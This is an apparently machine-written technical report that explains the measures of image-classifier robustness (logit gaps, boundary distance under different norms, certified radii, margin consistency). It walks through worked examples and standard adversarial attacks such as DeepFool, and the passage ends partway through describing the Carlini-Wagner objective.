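# Measuring how robust a trained classifier is: output gaps, boundary distance, boundary thickness and certified radii

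## Decision boundaries, perturbations and what a robustness measure reports

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for an image, or "malware" or "harmless" for a file. Its robustness is the degree to which its answers stay the same under small changes to the input. Test accuracy doesn't measure this, because a network can label nearly every test image correctly and still change its answer when someone alters the pixels by amounts no viewer would notice. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of such changes to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues evaded classifiers at test time with malicious inputs. Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness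 of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a well-known image network err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

This report covers four measures of a classifier's robustness, since no single number captures it. The output gap is how far the classifier's top score stands above the runner-up. The boundary distance is how far an input must move before the answer changes. The boundary thickness describes how gradually the scores change across the border between two classes. The certified radius is how far an input can provably move without changing the answer. These measures can disagree about which of two classifiers is more robust, and some take thousands of times more computation than others.

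### Scores, probabilities and the boundary

A neural network classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit, and answers with the class whose logit is highest. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

which people customarily read as probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the answer is the same whichever set one looks at.

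The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes it using the logit of class $y$ minus the largest other logit. This difference is positive wherever the network predicts $y$ and zero on the boundary of $y$. Many papers call the difference a "margin", but many also use "margin" for the distance from an input to the boundary, or for the corresponding distance inside a hidden layer. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) points out this confusion. Calling the difference in scores the "output gap" and the distance in input space the "boundary distance" avoids it.

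A very small classifier makes the difference concrete. Take two input features, $a$ and $b$, and two classes whose logits differ by

$$g(a, b) = 3a + 4b - 1.$$

The classifier answers class 1 where $g$ is positive and class 2 where it is negative, so its decision boundary is the straight line $3a + 4b = 1$. At the input $(1, 0)$, the difference is $3 - 1 = 2$, which is the logit gap. With two classes, the softmax depends only on this difference. It gives class 1 a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$ and class 2 the remaining 0.12, so the probability gap is about 0.76. Both gaps compare the classifier's outputs and do not measure the distance from the input to the boundary.

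### The size of a change

To speak of distance one needs a way to measure a perturbation $\delta$, the vector that someone adds to the input. Four measures dominate the literature:

- $\ell_0$ counts the altered coordinates (for images, usually the altered pixels).
- $\ell_1$ adds up the absolute changes.
- $\ell_2$ is ordinary Euclidean length.
- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any single coordinate.

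None of these norms tracks human perception well, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, give a reason to distrust quick comparisons between norms. In $d$ dimensions, the $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\eta\sqrt{d}$ contains the whole $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\eta$ and is far larger, so it is unsurprising that it also contains images that truly belong to another class. They think $\ell_\infty$ probably suits near-binary images such as scanned digits. For a toy set of greyish pictures of sports balls, where any two images differ by less than 0.11 in $\ell_\infty$, they find $\ell_2$ the better choice.

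Once the norm is fixed, the boundary distance of a classifier $f$ at an input $x$ is the solution of a minimisation problem:

$$d_p(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + \delta) \neq f(x).$$

This distance is also called the minimum distortion or robustness radius. Strictly, the smallest perturbation lands on the boundary, where the classes tie, and Fawzi and colleagues count a tie as a change of answer. A variant requires $f(x+\delta)$ to differ from the true label, so an input that the classifier already gets wrong has distance zero. The two versions coincide for any input that the classifier gets right. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) give them separate names in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*.

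For a linear score $g(x) = w \cdot x + c$ the problem has an exact solution. To reach the boundary, the perturbation has to cancel the score: $w \cdot \delta = -g(x)$. Hölder's inequality limits what a perturbation of a given size can achieve,

$$|w \cdot \delta| \le \|\delta\|_p \, \|w\|_q, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm of $\|\cdot\|_p$. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, while $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are duals of each other. Rearranging gives $\|\delta\|_p \ge |g(x)| / \|w\|_q$. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, write down a perturbation that meets this bound for every $p$ from 1 to infinity, so the right-hand side is the distance itself. In the example $w = (3, 4)$ and $g(1, 0) = 2$:

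| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of $w$ | Boundary distance | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$ | $2/5 = 0.4$ | $(-0.24, -0.32)$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $3 + 4 = 7$ | $2/7 \approx 0.29$ | $(-0.29, -0.29)$ |
| $\ell_1$ | $\max(3, 4) = 4$ | $2/4 = 0.5$ | $(0, -0.5)$ |

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, a perturbation can change every feature by the full amount, so the effects of all the weights add up. An $\ell_1$ budget limits the total change across features, so the most effective perturbation changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight.

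The ordering in the table (0.29, then 0.4, then 0.5) holds for every classifier because $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1$. In $d$ dimensions the $\ell_1$ distance can be up to $d$ times the $\ell_\infty$ distance, and a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 coordinates, so a distance quoted without its norm means very little. Göpfert and colleagues show that for a linear classifier, changing the norm multiplies every input's distance by the same constant, so distances can be converted from one norm to another. This conversion fails for curved boundaries. In their example with a parabola as the boundary, a set of points all at $\ell_2$ distance 1 have $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances that vary from point to point.

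### From one input to a test set

Boundary distance is defined for a single input. To describe a whole classifier, Fawzi and colleagues average the $\ell_2$ distance over the data distribution. They contrast this with the margin of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier whose training places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. That margin is a minimum over the training set, so one point beside the boundary can make it tiny. The same point would barely change the average, so the average can also hide a cluster of fragile inputs among many safe ones. If the support vector machine uses a kernel to draw curved boundaries, its margin is measured in a transformed feature space, whereas Fawzi and colleagues measure distance in the input space, where an adversary makes changes.

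Their toy problem shows why accuracy cannot replace average distance to the decision boundary as a measure of robustness. Each image contains one vertical or horizontal line, and vertical images are very slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier that sums the pixels makes no errors because it detects the difference in brightness. A quadratic classifier that detects the line's orientation also makes no errors. On 2-by-2 images, with the brightness offset they chose, the average distance is 0.1 for the linear classifier and about 0.71 for the quadratic one. As the offset shrinks, the linear classifier's average distance approaches zero, while the quadratic classifier's stays the same.

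On real images of the handwritten digits 4 and 5, a linear support vector machine had a test error of 7%, and the estimated average distance from an image to the decision boundary was only 0.08. The average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72. The same classifier tolerated random noise of size 0.97, about twelve times the average distance to the boundary, so images may lie very close to the boundary even when a classifier tolerates random noise. Fawzi and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers the ratio of tolerated noise to boundary distance grows like $\sqrt{d}$.

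The more common summary is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under every perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon$. If inputs that are misclassified without any perturbation count as having distance zero, robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs whose distance exceeds $\varepsilon$. Plotting it against $\varepsilon$ gives the robustness curve. Risse and colleagues plot the share of failures instead, which is one minus robust accuracy. The curve contains the full distribution of distances, and the area under it equals the average distance, with the zeros included. Robust accuracy at one $\varepsilon$ is a single point on this curve. The curves of two classifiers can cross, so their ranking may depend on which $\varepsilon$ is chosen.

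### Exact values, bounds and proxies

All of this requires knowing the distance to the decision boundary, which is almost never known for deep networks. For networks built from ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input, the problem of finding it exactly is NP-complete, as *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) notes. Every known exact method can take time that grows extremely quickly with the size of the network. Carlini and Wagner describe how one can instead prove a lower bound on the distance or construct an attack that demonstrates an upper bound.

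Any perturbation that changes the answer gives an upper bound, because the smallest such perturbation can be no larger. If an attack on the example classifier changes only feature $a$, it must move the input from $(1, 0)$ to $(1/3, 0)$, an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.67, although the true distance to the boundary is 0.4. A certificate gives a lower bound. If $g$ can change by at most $L$ per unit of $\ell_2$ distance (such an $L$ is a Lipschitz constant), no perturbation shorter than $2/L$ can bring $g$ from 2 to 0. The smallest valid $L$ here is 5, which gives exactly 0.4. Someone who could only establish $L = 8$ would certify a radius of 0.25, which is valid but smaller than the true distance.

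These errors also affect robust accuracy. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the clumsy attack fails, so an input that is not robust is counted as robust. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the loose certificate fails, so a robust input is counted as unproven. Attacks therefore overestimate robust accuracy and certificates underestimate it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a single failed attack is no evidence of robustness, since the attack may have been too weak or its optimisation badly conditioned. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a certificate as sound but not complete, meaning that approval guarantees stability within the radius but refusal does not imply vulnerability. Approval does not imply that the prediction is correct either, and Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate for a confidently wrong prediction guarantees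 only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

The bounds can be far apart. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared certified lower bounds on the $\ell_\infty$ distance with upper bounds found by an attack, using networks for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the upper bounds were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the lower bounds. The true distances lie in between, and one cannot tell from the bounds alone whether the attack or the certificate is further off.

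Some robustness measures give no bound on the boundary distance. The output gap, for example, may rise and fall with that distance, but no inequality connects the two unless one also knows how fast the scores can change. Brau and colleagues note that without a known and small Lipschitz constant, a large gap carries no information about robustness. The gap can still be useful in practice as a proxy. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) found that it follows the distance closely on some robust models and poorly on others, so its usefulness on any given model should be checked by experiment.

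### What a measurement costs

Computation is usually measured in passes through the network. A forward pass computes the logits for an input. A backward pass runs the calculation in reverse to compute a gradient, which is the rate at which a chosen score changes with each coordinate of the input. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, count forward and backward passes together as queries, so that attacks with very different designs can be compared.

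Computing the output gap takes one forward pass, as does computing a certificate for a network designed to have a known Lipschitz constant. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a prediction by classifying many noisy copies of the input, takes about 2,000 forward passes per image, according to Zargarbashi and colleagues. Attacks take a similar number or more. Scionis and colleagues limit their combinations of attacks to between 4,000 and 12,000 queries, and report up to 7,566 for AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of four attacks.

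### Adversarial training

The cost matters doubly when a measure has to run inside a training loop. Adversarial training, the best-known way to make a classifier more robust, replaces each training example with a perturbed version that the current network handles badly. For training pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, network parameters $\theta$ and a loss function $\mathcal{L}$ that is large when the network errs, the objective is

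$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i\big).$$

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so each training step approximates it with an attack. Training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out, and does not guarantee that the finished network is robust.

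Adversarially trained models tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 of them, taken from the public leaderboard RobustBench, with ordinary models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most robust model classifies 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. The robust model's accuracy falls to 75.28% when AutoAttack can shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Its true robust accuracy is at most 75.28%, because another attack could find errors that AutoAttack missed.

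## The gap between the two largest output scores

The output gap takes a single forward pass and a subtraction. For an input $x$ with logits $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$ and predicted class $i$, the logit gap is

$$\gamma(x) = z_i(x) - \max_{j \neq i} z_j(x).$$

The probability gap is the same difference after the softmax, $p_i(x) - \max_{j \neq i} p_j(x)$. Neither gap needs the correct label, so an operator can compute both on live inputs. Training data come with a label $y$, and there many papers use the true-class gap instead:

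$$M(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x).$$

The true-class gap equals the logit gap on every input that the classifier gets right and is negative on the inputs it gets wrong. At the input $(1, 0)$, where the example classifier has a logit gap of 2, the true-class gap would be $-2$ if the correct answer were class 2.

With two classes, the logit gap determines the probability gap. With more classes, it determines only the ratio of the top two probabilities, $p_i / p_j = e^{\gamma}$, and their difference also depends on the total probability of the remaining classes. For example, a logit gap of 2 gives a probability gap of 0.76 with two classes, but only 0.06 with a hundred classes if ninety-nine of them tie for second place. Ranking inputs by logit gap can therefore give a different order from ranking them by probability gap.

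### From a gap to a distance

Measured in the space of the scores themselves, the logit gap is a distance, up to a constant. *FragileFlow* (2026) proves that the prediction holds as long as every score moves by less than half the gap. The reason is simple: the leader can fall by less than half the gap and the runner-up can rise by less than half, so they can't meet. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove the Euclidean counterpart. If a change to the input shifts the vector of logits by $\Delta$ and the answer flips, then

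$$\gamma(x) \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2,$$

and no constant smaller than $\sqrt{2}$ would do. Both results hold for any classifier at all. The price of that generality is that neither limits how far the scores move when the input moves.

One layer further back, an exact distance is still available. Most networks end in a linear layer, which turns a vector of features $h(x)$ into logits $z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$. In the space of features the boundary between two classes is therefore flat, and the formula for linear classifiers applies. The distance from $h(x)$ to the boundary with class $j$ is

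$$\frac{z_i(x) - z_j(x)}{\|w_i - w_j\|_q},$$

and the distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest of these values over all rivals $j$. The nearest rival need not be the runner-up, because a class with a lower score may have a weight vector that differs more from $w_i$. If all the weight vectors lie equally far apart, the denominators are equal and the logit gap is proportional to the distance in feature space.

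Getting from the features to the input takes an approximation. Near $x$, the difference between two logits, $g_j = z_i - z_j$, behaves roughly like a linear function:

$$g_j(x + \delta) \approx g_j(x) + \nabla g_j(x) \cdot \delta.$$

Setting the right-hand side to zero and applying Hölder's inequality, exactly as in the linear case, gives the first-order estimate of the boundary distance:

$$\hat{d}_p(x) = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{z_i(x) - z_j(x)}{\|\nabla z_i(x) - \nabla z_j(x)\|_q}.$$

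Computing it takes one backward pass for each rival class considered, or a single pass if only the runner-up matters. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes a training loss that uses the same approximation to widen the margin at any chosen layer of a network.

For the example classifier the estimate is exact: $2/5 = 0.4$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. For a curved score it can be too low or too high, so it isn't a bound. Replacing the logit difference $g$ with its cube changes neither the classifier's answers nor its boundary, but at $(1, 0)$ the score is now 8 and its gradient has length $3 \cdot 2^2 \cdot 5 = 60$, so the estimate falls to 0.13. Using the probability gap instead of the logit gap makes the estimate too high. That gap is 0.76 and its gradient has length 1.05, which gives an estimate of 0.73, although the true distance is still 0.4.

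### Rescaling the logits

Scaling up a classifier's logits widens the gap between the two largest without changing any of its answers. Multiplying both logits of the example classifier by ten raises the logit gap at $(1, 0)$ from 2 to 20, and the probability of class 1 from 0.88 to 0.999999998. The boundary, now written $30a + 40b = 10$, is the same line as before, so its distance from $(1, 0)$ is still 0.4. Judged by the gap, the rescaled version would seem far more robust, even though both versions give the same answer on every input.

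Rescaling the logits does not change the first-order estimate if it uses the logit gap, because the gradient grows by the same factor as the gap, so the estimate is still $20/50 = 0.4$. The estimate fails if it uses the probability gap. At the larger scale the probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that their gradient almost vanishes, and the estimated distance is nearly five million. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses the logit version to put separately trained classifiers on one scale. It divides each logit gap by the largest drop that the gradient predicts for a perturbation of the permitted size. In the example, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.3, the predicted drop at the original scale is $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$, and the ratio is 1.33 at either scale. If the gap were linear in the input, a ratio above 1 would mean that no permitted perturbation could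 change the predicted class. The method has to leave out inputs whose gradient is numerically zero.

Trained networks differ in the scale of their logit gaps. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) measured these gaps in three ordinary image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-56 had a median gap of 14.4 and a median top probability above 0.99999. The median gap was 5.5 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, and 8.3 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Such gaps give no protection against an adversary. Kalita and Singh attacked four ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, including a ResNet-56, and changed essentially every prediction by altering each colour value by at most 8/255.

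A classifier can also have low top probabilities and still give stable predictions. Kalita and Singh retrained the last layer of a small network for only 50 steps. The resulting classifier labelled 79% of images correctly with an average top probability of 0.26, compared with 92% and 0.96 when the layer was fully trained. They then applied six mild changes to each image, such as a two-degree rotation, slight noise and JPEG compression. The predictions stayed the same 91% of the time for the briefly trained classifier and 94% for the fully trained one.

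The gap can still rank inputs within a single classifier, because multiplying every logit gap by a common factor leaves their order unchanged. But the scores may react more strongly to changes around some inputs than around others, which could make this ranking unreliable. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) state this concern as a theorem in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*. They define sensitivity as the Lipschitz constant of the logits within a small neighbourhood of the input. The theorem says that however large a gap, however small a loss and however high a sensitivity we choose, some classifier has all three at some input.

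The theorem is true but weaker than it looks, because multiplying the example's logits by a large enough constant satisfies it at $(1, 0)$ without moving the boundary. High sensitivity is dangerous only when it is large relative to the gap, which is why *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) bounds the robust radius by the ratio of the gap to the sensitivity.

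### Margin consistency

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues tested whether large gaps and large distances go together in real networks. They call a classifier margin-consistent if the logit gap puts inputs in the same order as the boundary distance does. For any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$d(x_1) \le d(x_2) \iff \gamma(x_1) \le \gamma(x_2).$$

One can prove that a classifier is margin-consistent if and only if, for every distance $\varepsilon$, some cut-off on the gap perfectly separates the inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary from the rest. Margin consistency is therefore exactly the property needed to find fragile inputs using the gap.

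If both measures order the inputs in a finite sample identically, the cut-off can be the gap of the input furthest from the boundary among those within $\varepsilon$ of it. Inputs closer to the boundary then have gaps at or below this value, and inputs further away have larger gaps. For the converse, suppose that two inputs are out of order, so that the one nearer to the boundary has a gap at least as large as the other's. If $\varepsilon$ is the distance of the nearer input, any cut-off high enough to flag it also flags the further one, which is a false alarm.

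No real network meets the definition perfectly, so the experiments use the Kendall rank correlation to measure how close each one comes. This is the share of pairs of inputs that the two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect consistency. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.75 means the two measures agree on about 88% of pairs, and a value of 0.28 means they agree on 64%.

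Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 classifiers, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. All had some form of adversarial training, and most came from the public RobustBench collection. Ordinary networks would have made a poor test because nearly all their inputs lie very close to the boundary. For each of the 10,000 test images, they estimated the $\ell_\infty$ boundary distance with FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. They put no limit on the perturbation's size so that every image would get a distance.

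These distances are upper bounds, so a correlation with them could partly reflect where FAB works well. As a check, the team counted the correctly classified images with an estimated distance above 8/255 and compared their share with the robust accuracy that AutoAttack gives at that perturbation size. The two differed by 1.3 percentage points on average for CIFAR-10 and by 0.48 for CIFAR-100. This makes large errors around 8/255 unlikely, though the check covers only that distance.

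The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.85 and were at least 0.68 for all but two of the classifiers. The table also shows how well the gap identifies vulnerable images, those whose distance is at most 8/255. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable image has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen robust one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The last column gives the share of robust images that a cut-off wrongly flags when it is high enough to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

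| Classifiers | Score | Kendall correlation | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (13) | Logit gap | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10, all but two (17) | Logit gap | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 13% to 33% |
| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Logit gap | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| | Learned pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |
| Ding and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Logit gap | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
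| | Learned pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |

The result carries over fairly well to other settings. For ten CIFAR-10 classifiers trained for $\ell_2$ robustness, the correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.80. For five ImageNet classifiers, tested on 1,000 images, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.78. Replacing the gap with the exact distance in the last feature layer changed the correlation by at most 0.04.

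However, the scale problem makes a cut-off found on one classifier useless on another. Catching 95% of the vulnerable images required a cut-off of 1.20 on one CIFAR-10 classifier and 11.04 on another. The classifier with the larger gaps was less robust, with a robust accuracy of 37% compared with 51% for the other.

Both exceptions were trained with methods designed to push the decision boundary directly away from the training images. One is from Ding and colleagues, and the other is from Xu and colleagues' *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*. Optimising the distance directly may weaken its correlation with the gap, but two classifiers are little evidence for that, and an $\ell_2$ classifier from Ding and colleagues had a correlation of 0.66. Weak robustness does not explain the exceptions. The classifier from Xu and colleagues had a robust accuracy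 of 64%, among the highest in the test, and across all the classifiers Ngnawé and colleagues found no dependence of the correlation on robust accuracy.

For these two, they trained a substitute called the pseudo-margin, a small five-layer network that predicts the FAB distance from the classifier's last-layer features. They used 5,000 training images and held back a fifth of them for validation. As the table shows, the pseudo-margin recovers much of the lost ordering, so the features must have contained information about the distance that the gap did not reflect. The method still requires attacking those 5,000 images first, but after that each new input needs only one forward pass and negligible extra computation.

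Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the logit gap follows the boundary distance because the layers before the last one act locally like an isometry, a map that preserves distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions that lead straight towards the boundary. The nearest boundary point in input space would then map to the nearest boundary point in feature space, and the distances to these two points would be proportional. Their evidence is correlational. The distance between an image's features and those of its nearest adversarial example rises with the boundary distance, and the logit gap rises with that feature distance.

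A small Lipschitz constant would not ensure that inputs rank the same by gap as by boundary distance. It only limits how large the gap can be at a given distance, so an input far from the boundary may still have a tiny gap. To first order, the gap is the boundary distance times the dual norm of the gradient, so the two rankings agree if that norm varies little across inputs. In the linear example, the norm is constant.

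An older and cruder proxy, *ROBY*, relies on the same assumption. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) score a whole classifier by how tightly the features of each class's inputs cluster around their centre and how far apart the centres of different classes lie. They report that, on ten networks, the scores matched the success rates of a strong attack and took 1% of the time the attack did. But ROBY gives no value for a single input, and distances between features reflect distances between images only to the extent that the network preserves them.

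Ngnawé and colleagues list several limits of their work. Checking for margin consistency requires attacks that succeed on enough inputs. Distance to the nearest boundary point does not measure how much of the neighbourhood is unsafe, so two inputs at the same distance may differ in how vulnerable they are. Training long after the training error has reached zero could remove margin consistency, because the features of each class then collapse towards a single point (an effect called neural collapse).

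They also tested only images from the distribution the classifiers had trained on. They found that FAB's adversarial examples had tiny gaps, well below the detection cut-offs, as expected from an attack that looks for points right at the boundary. But an attacker has no reason to stop at the boundary. Kalita and Singh ran projected gradient descent, an attack that keeps increasing the loss after the answer has changed, on 14 ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. With changes of up to 8/255, using a low top probability to detect the attacked images gave an AUROC of 0.02, because the classifiers were nearly always more confident on the attacked images than on the clean ones.

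### Later tests and uses

The ranking can be used to estimate robust accuracy on a large test set. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random images, found the gap that best matched a distance of 8/255, and counted the correctly classified images in the whole set with larger gaps. For most classifiers, attacking 300 images was enough to bring the average error below two percentage points. The estimates were poor for the two inconsistent classifiers.

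Researchers have also used the gap to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, by perturbing only some of the images in each batch. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) draws images with a weight of $1 / (|M(x)| + \epsilon)$, where $M$ is the true-class gap and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This favours images that presumably lie near the boundary. Because the weight uses the absolute value, images that the network gets badly wrong are unlikely to be chosen, as are those it gets confidently right.

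Asante and colleagues instead select images by sensitivity. They flip, shift or partly erase each image, divide the change in the logits by the change in the input, and perturb the images with the highest ratios. With 20% to 30% of each batch perturbed, their classifiers reached robust accuracy comparable to or higher than that of the alternatives. This suggests that local sensitivity is a useful signal in its own right, though comparing complete training methods doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the selection rule.

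In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied margin consistency to 143 microscope slides of lung cancer. They gave slides with small gaps more weight in training, and report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation for the alignment between the feature space and the logits. Because the last layer is linear, these two are closely related by construction, so the correlations are not evidence that the gap follows the boundary distance in the images themselves.

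Kalita and Singh measured how far six mild, non-adversarial changes shifted the logits, across 84 runs on four image datasets. For convolutional networks, the size of the shift had almost no correlation with the gap ($-0.02$), so the images that flipped were mostly those that had small gaps to begin with. For this kind of change, the gap from a single forward pass therefore provides most of the information about which images will flip.

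They turned this into a guarantee of a statistical kind:

1. Take 1,000 unlabelled images, apply the six changes to each, and record $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest shift in the logits.
2. Choose a tolerated error rate $\beta$, and find the cut-off that all but a share $\beta$ of the recorded values stay within.
3. Approve a new image if its logit gap exceeds the cut-off.

By the flip inequality, an approved image can flip only if its shift exceeds the cut-off, which has a probability of at most $\beta$ for images from the same source. Rescaling doesn't affect this, because it changes the shifts and the gaps by the same factor. With $\beta$ at 5%, the rule approved 23% of images on average, and in the worst run 0.3% of images were both approved and flipped.

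The share of images the rule approved varied widely. It was 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, another set of photographs. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images it was under 1%. The guarantee covers only those six changes, so it can't replace a certified radius.

### When the outputs themselves change

There is one setting in which the logit gap needs no correction at all. Companies that sell access to a classifier often return its full list of probabilities, and a competitor can train a copy (the "student") on them. Ullah and Khojasteh study a defence that distorts the returned probabilities to spoil the copy. It adds $\lambda \Delta_k$ to the log-probability of each class $k$, where $\Delta_k$ estimates how much a higher value for that class would harm the student, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The top class $i$ then leads a rival $j$ by

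$$(z_i - z_j) - \lambda(\Delta_j - \Delta_i),$$

so the answer flips once $\lambda$ exceeds $(z_i - z_j)/(\Delta_j - \Delta_i)$ for some rival that gains from the distortion. The perturbation acts on the scores directly. No gradient or distance in input space enters the calculation, and the formula is exact.

Ullah and Khojasteh used only these thresholds to predict how much accuracy the distorted classifier would lose. At $\lambda = 1$ on CIFAR-100, they predicted a loss of 34.9 percentage points and measured 33.3. Predictions for inputs with small gaps flip first, and 13.4% of the CIFAR-100 inputs had a gap below 1.

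Dividing all the logits by a temperature of 4 changes no answer and no boundary distance, but it divides every threshold by 4. A distortion of strength 0.2 lowered the CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy by at most one or two points at the original scale, but by 25.1 points at a temperature of 4, close to the predicted 26.9. The proposed remedy is to cap the strength separately for each input, just short of the point where its gap would close. This keeps the served answers the same on every input, and a student trained on the distorted CIFAR-100 probabilities still loses 17.4 points.

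## Searching for the smallest adversarial perturbation

A simple formula gives the strength at which a perturbation applied directly to a classifier's scores flips the answer. There is no such formula for a perturbation of the input, which has to pass through every layer of the network first. The linear example is easy because the same weight vector applies everywhere, and it gives both the most direct way to the boundary and the rate at which the score falls along it. In a ReLU network, the weights that apply depend on which units are active, so the score's linear function changes from one small region of inputs to the next. An exact solver would have to find the region containing the nearest boundary point, and a network of ordinary size has too many regions to check one by one.

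Adversarial attacks estimate the boundary distance by starting at or near the input, following gradients towards the decision boundary, and keeping the smallest perturbation they find that changes the predicted class. The search can get stuck at a boundary point that is closer to the input than neighbouring boundary points but isn't the closest overall, so the result is only an upper bound on the boundary distance. For images, every colour value must also stay within its valid range, usually 0 to 1.

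### Repeated linearisation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, dealt with the lack of a formula by using the linear one again and again. For two classes whose logits differ by $g$, their attack repeats three steps from the current point $x_i$:

1. Compute $g(x_i)$ and its gradient, which together define a linear approximation of $g$.
2. Move to the nearest point at which this approximation is zero:
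$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{g(x_i)}{\|\nabla g(x_i)\|_2^2}\, \nabla g(x_i).$$
3. Stop if the classifier's answer has changed.

The search often converges to the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02. With more than two classes, each iteration computes a first-order estimate of the distance to every other class and moves the input toward the nearest one.

On the shared example, $g(a,b) = 3a + 4b - 1$, one step reaches the boundary. At $(1, 0)$ the score is 2 and the gradient is $(3, 4)$, so the step is $-\tfrac{2}{25}(3, 4) = (-0.24, -0.32)$. It lands on $(0.76, -0.32)$, where $g$ is zero, and its length, 0.4, is the true distance to the boundary. The extra 2% lengthens the step to 0.408 and lowers the score to $-0.04$, which puts the point in class 2.

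Adding a term $5b^2$ to the score bends the boundary into a parabola but doesn't change the score or the gradient at $(1, 0)$, so the first step is the same. It now stops short of the boundary, at $(0.76, -0.32)$, where the score is still 0.51. The gradient there is $(3, 0.8)$, so the second step goes in a different direction. After three steps the search is almost on the curve, 0.54 from $(1, 0)$. The nearest point on the curve is near $(0.56, -0.24)$, 0.50 from $(1, 0)$, so the first-order estimate of 0.4 was too low and the search's final distance is too high.

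The error arises because each step takes the shortest route from the current point and the method never refers back to the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. It was attractive because it was fast, taking 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop for one CIFAR-10 network. The optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than 50 seconds and found slightly larger perturbations.

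### A penalty on the logit gap

Carlini and Wagner put the size of the perturbation into the objective. For a chosen wrong class $t$, their $\ell_2$ attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{j \neq t} z_j(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; 0\Big).$$

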